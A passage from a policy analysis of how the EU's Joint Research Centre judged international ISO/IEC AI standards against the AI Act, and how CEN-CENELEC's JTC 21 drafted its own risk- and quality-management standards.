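The May analysis was thus independent of the bodies that would write the standards, but not of the Commission, which requests the standards and decides whether to cite them. There is no evidence that policy staff changed any finding. Their involvement may have helped JTC 21 by showing early on what the Commission would accept, but it makes the report less useful as an outside opinion if the Commission and the standards bodies disagree about whether an international standard is adequate.

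JRC experts carried out the January 2023 reviews, and the report mentions the policy staff only in its acknowledgements. But the JRC ran AI Watch, the project behind the report, in collaboration with DG CNECT. The JRC's 2024 brief lists Evas and André as authors again, along with Thierry Boulangé, another DG CNECT colleague thanked in the January 2023 report.

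## Why existing international standards were judged insufficient, and what followed

By October 2024 the AI Act was final, so the Joint Research Centre could compare standards with the law instead of a proposal. In the brief it published that month, it treated ISO/IEC standards as useful sources, but expected standards that JTC 21 drafts itself to set most of the general requirements. Its main objection was that the international standards address different risks from those the Act covers.

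### Risks to organisations and risks to people

ISO/IEC standards mostly help an organisation protect its own objectives, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For example, a bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants might accept wrongful refusals as a small loss of business, even though a wrongly refused applicant can lose a home.

International standards also tend to address the organisation using AI, whereas the Act sets requirements for the AI system. A company can have sound policies and trained staff and still release an unsafe product. The Joint Research Centre therefore wanted standards to cover a product from conception through to monitoring and updates after sale.

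Some of the international work consists only of guidance, which cannot give a presumption of conformity. But the brief also warned that a standard with too many requirements, especially abstract ones, would be "highly counterproductive". It called for precise criteria that a provider could follow and an assessor could check.

Existing international standards also did not cover many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. This criticism will probably become outdated sooner than the others. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) issues with a JTC 21 task group, reported that SC 42 was already updating two foundational standards because of interest in generative AI. Such updates can add new techniques to a standard without changing whose risks it manages.

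### Risk management, quality management and cybersecurity

For risk management, the Joint Research Centre recommended drawing on product safety standards, with additions for software and fundamental rights. A standard would have to require providers to identify foreseeable risks, choose measures against them, and test whether those measures work, using suitable metrics and thresholds. It would not have to prescribe a remedy for every system.

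On quality management, the brief describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act". It still identifies relevant technical and organisational clauses in that standard, and suggests that a new standard refer to them while focusing on the risks the Act addresses.

The ISO/IEC 27000 family of cybersecurity standards already covers the computer infrastructure on which an AI system runs. It is less suited to attacks on the AI itself, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, or model evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs that cause errors. International work on these threats consisted mostly of guidance, such as ISO/IEC 27090, which JTC 21 was considering for adoption as a technical report.

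The Joint Research Centre (JRC) proposed that standards require a security risk assessment and mitigation plan for high-risk systems. Standards could also set security objectives and specify how to test whether a system meets them. The JRC expected these objectives to apply mainly to the whole system, citing *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, its 2023 report by Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues. The focus on the whole system matters because developers cannot always remove a weakness from a model. For example, an attacker might feed false sensor readings to a model that helps control a water supply. Even if the model cannot detect them, the surrounding system can limit how far the model may change the water pressure and alert an operator.

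The brief is more favourable to international work in other areas. It says a planned ISO/IEC taxonomy, a structured list of the information to disclose about an AI system, could be a "solid foundation" for transparency, provided it covers everything the Act requires, including risks to individuals and society. A European standard could then specify what providers must do with each item. The brief also finds usable material in ISO/IEC work on robustness and in ISO's general standards for conformity assessment.

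### The six core standards of 2021 under the new criteria

In 2021, Nativi and De Nigris identified six core standards by matching their texts to the Commission's proposal. The 2024 brief judges only one of these by name, ISO/IEC 42001, but its criteria can also be applied to the other five. The last column below comes from the August 2024 project list that ETUC published with its newsletter.

| Standard | Main problem under the 2024 criteria | JTC 21's plan in August 2024 |
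|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Serves the organisation's objectives | Adoption under discussion, but not as a harmonised standard |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | Serves the organisation's objectives and gives only guidance | Already adopted; separate European standard in progress |
| ISO/IEC 38507, governance of AI | Advises governing bodies | Not listed |
| ISO/IEC 24027, bias | Technical report without requirements | Already adopted, outside the Commission's request |
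| ISO/IEC 5338, life cycle processes | Covers development in general, not specifically harm to people | Not listed |
| ISO/IEC 4213, classification performance | Covers only one type of AI task | Refer to it from a European standard |

ISO/IEC 23894, 38507 and 24027 are insufficient whatever their subject, because they advise or explain instead of setting requirements. ISO/IEC 5338 and 4213 come closer, because ISO/IEC 5338 covers a product's whole life cycle, as the Joint Research Centre wanted, and ISO/IEC 4213 helps measure how well a system performs. Neither could support an article of the Act on its own, but a European standard could use them for particular tasks.

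ISO/IEC 42001 passes some of the tests because it applies across sectors and contains requirements that an auditor can check, such as those on the duties of top management and the correction of failures. But an organisation can meet these requirements while pursuing objectives that differ from the Act's. Although the standard received a full score for human oversight in 2021, that score did not establish whether a provider that follows it must build and test controls that let a person override a particular system.

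ISO/IEC 23894 would be harder to adapt to the Act than ISO/IEC 42001. Standards writers could redirect a management clause from ISO/IEC 42001 towards the Act's aims. To adapt ISO/IEC 23894, they would have to change the kind of risk it manages and turn its advice into requirements, which amounts to writing a new standard.

### JTC 21 writes its own standards

By September 2024, JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, one on risk management and the other on trustworthiness, which covers logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. ETUC attributes this to "the specificities of the European context". JTC 21 had also approved a separate European project on quality management. But it was still working with ISO/IEC's SC 42 on logging, the transparency taxonomy and the evaluation of language systems.

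The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, addresses the Joint Research Centre's main objection. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version sent to national members for comment, states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Under this draft, a provider first sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then examines the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, and estimates and evaluates the risks. Other clauses cover risk controls, the risk that remains after them, testing (including in real-world conditions), and information gathered after sale. Some of the definitions come from standards for medical devices, in keeping with the brief's advice to learn from product safety. The draft was open to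 comment in Germany until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

The quality management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), borrows more from international work. Its October 2025 version defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which also considers customers' expectations.

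The draft separates threats to the management system from threats to people. Clause 6.1 covers anything that might stop the management system from working, such as a lack of expertise. Clause 8.1 requires a risk management system for each AI system, aimed at protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and allows the provider to use prEN 18228 for this.

Several clauses, including those on top management and quality objectives, are modified versions of clauses in ISO/IEC 42001. The passage on documenting failures is identical. An annex maps the two texts to each other and shows no ISO/IEC 42001 counterpart for two parts of the draft:

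- the strategy for complying with regulation
- clause 9, which covers suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents

The map is only approximate, because the passage copied from ISO/IEC 42001 is in clause 9. It also matches headings but does not show whether meeting one clause satisfies the other, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would still have to compare the texts in detail.

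The draft failed its first vote. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that too few national members voted in favour, that those members represented too few people, and that the draft drew 1,288 comments. The standard published in July 2026 may therefore differ from the October text.

### The case for using international standards

JTC 21 itself argued for staying close to ISO/IEC. According to the project list in ETUC's 2024 newsletter, the committee used international work wherever possible "to minimize divergence and speed up delivery". A company that sells worldwide would rather follow one standard than two, and ISO/IEC 42001 was available from 2023, nearly three years before its European counterpart. The European Union also says, in a recital to the Digital Omnibus, that late standards helped make compliance more burdensome for companies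 than expected.

The European Commission addressed the substance of this case in its 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. It had assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 and found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. Citing the standard would have saved drafting time, but authorities would have had to presume that providers following it met duties it was not written to cover.

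The international route was not always faster. Adam Leon Smith, who edited the home-grown draft on quality management, noted in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this draft had reached the Enquiry before a draft on logging led by ISO/IEC. This is a single comparison, and the quality management draft then failed its vote. Home-grown drafting clearly caused delay, but international drafting would not necessarily have avoided it.

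Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can keep much of their work. The British standards body's product page, *BS EN 18286:2026* (BSI, 2026), advises them to use the mapping between their existing management system and the Act's obligations. The October 2025 draft did not require a separate quality management system. Much of the extra work is in regulatory strategy, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, which the Act itself requires, so a provider would have these duties even if the Commission had cited ISO/IEC 42001.

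JTC 21 also went ahead with adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard, with no legal effect under the Act. European companies can so use both standards, but they may confuse the one that only carries a European label with the one that gives a presumption of conformity.

### Can a standard settle questions of rights?

Critics from civil society and academia doubt that even a European standard can do what the Act requires. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argues that neither the Act nor its technical standards are likely to resolve the hard legal and political questions in its requirements. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the proposed Act and the draft standardisation request both linked standards to fundamental rights without specifying how the two relate.

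The European Commission has since added some detail in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which requires CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and to report how they have kept the standards in line with EU law on those rights. The Commission also points out that member states and the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard even after it has been cited in the Official Journal.

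These safeguards cover how the standards are developed, but the critics are asking how much interference with a right is acceptable. The draft prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but CEN-CENELEC does not set the acceptable level. An annex discusses how to set such criteria for fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning it contains no requirements. The standard could require the bank to measure how often its loan system wrongly refuses applicants from each group. The bank would still decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable, subject to other law and later review by authorities or courts.

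The quality management draft also gives the people affected a weak position. According to CEN-CENELEC, it says providers "should consider" consulting them or their representatives about fundamental rights, which is only a recommendation. The brief had asked for clear criteria and priorities, not a prescribed measure for every system. The drafts make progress on that narrower aim by requiring providers to examine and document harm to people. The critics' doubt remains because providers still make the most contested judgement themselves.

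### How far the JRC influenced the outcome

The 2025 request closely resembles the brief but does not mention the JRC. In recital 16, the European Commission instructs standards bodies not to base harmonised standards on ISO or IEC texts unless these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and objectives. The Commission also asks for objectively verifiable criteria and a focus on the specific risks of high-risk systems.

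The order of events suggests that the brief recorded a position the Commission already held. The Joint Research Centre cites a webinar that the Commission's AI Office gave on 30 May 2024 for its verdict on ISO/IEC 42001. By the end of August, JTC 21 had noted in its project list that the Commission would not harmonise the standard. JTC 21 had also declined joint development with ISO/IEC before the brief appeared.

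The May 2023 report is more likely to have influenced these decisions, because it came before them and the brief cites it for the claim about organisational objectives. But three Commission policy officials co-wrote it, so the analysis and the policy may have developed together. The published documents do not show which came first.

The evidence that the JRC's analyses influenced the 2023 request is weaker. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022), dated 5 December, already covered the requirements for high-risk systems, quality management and conformity assessment. The JRC had published only the 2021 report by then, although its staff could have advised colleagues privately.

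In *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, Shrishak (2023) also claims credit for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, linking the request to criticism the council made in early 2022. The council had objected that the proposed Act relied on accuracy metrics, which can mislead. The 2025 request distinguishes accuracy in the sense of a system's ability to do its task from the narrower statistical measure.

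Some of the agreement with the brief has a common source. The definition of risk in the 2025 request comes from the Act. According to the Lithuanian standards body's project page, the planned cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers AI-specific vulnerabilities, but Article 15 already requires this. The Commission also reviews drafts with a general checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under that checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. These points match the brief's criteria, but the checklist applies to harmonised standards on any subject.

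The evidence that the JRC helped review drafts is firmer. In August 2024, JTC 21 noted that it needed to agree with the Commission and the JRC on the scope and depth of its text on accuracy thresholds. CEN and CENELEC recognised JRC representatives as institutional stakeholders, and some JRC staff have access to the committee's working documents.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Joint Research Centre (JRC) and DG CNECT reviewed all the draft harmonised standards. According to the European Commission, the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The JRC had asked for precise and mutually consistent standards in a brief four months earlier, but this had not been enough to secure them. The Commission says the review clarified its expectations for JTC 21's experts, so the review is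 the clearest documented way JRC staff could have affected the texts.

The Commission does not say which comments came from the JRC or which changes followed. Outsiders would need the comments and successive drafts to trace a particular clause to the JRC, but the Commission argues that it must refuse public access to preparatory material for standards because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).
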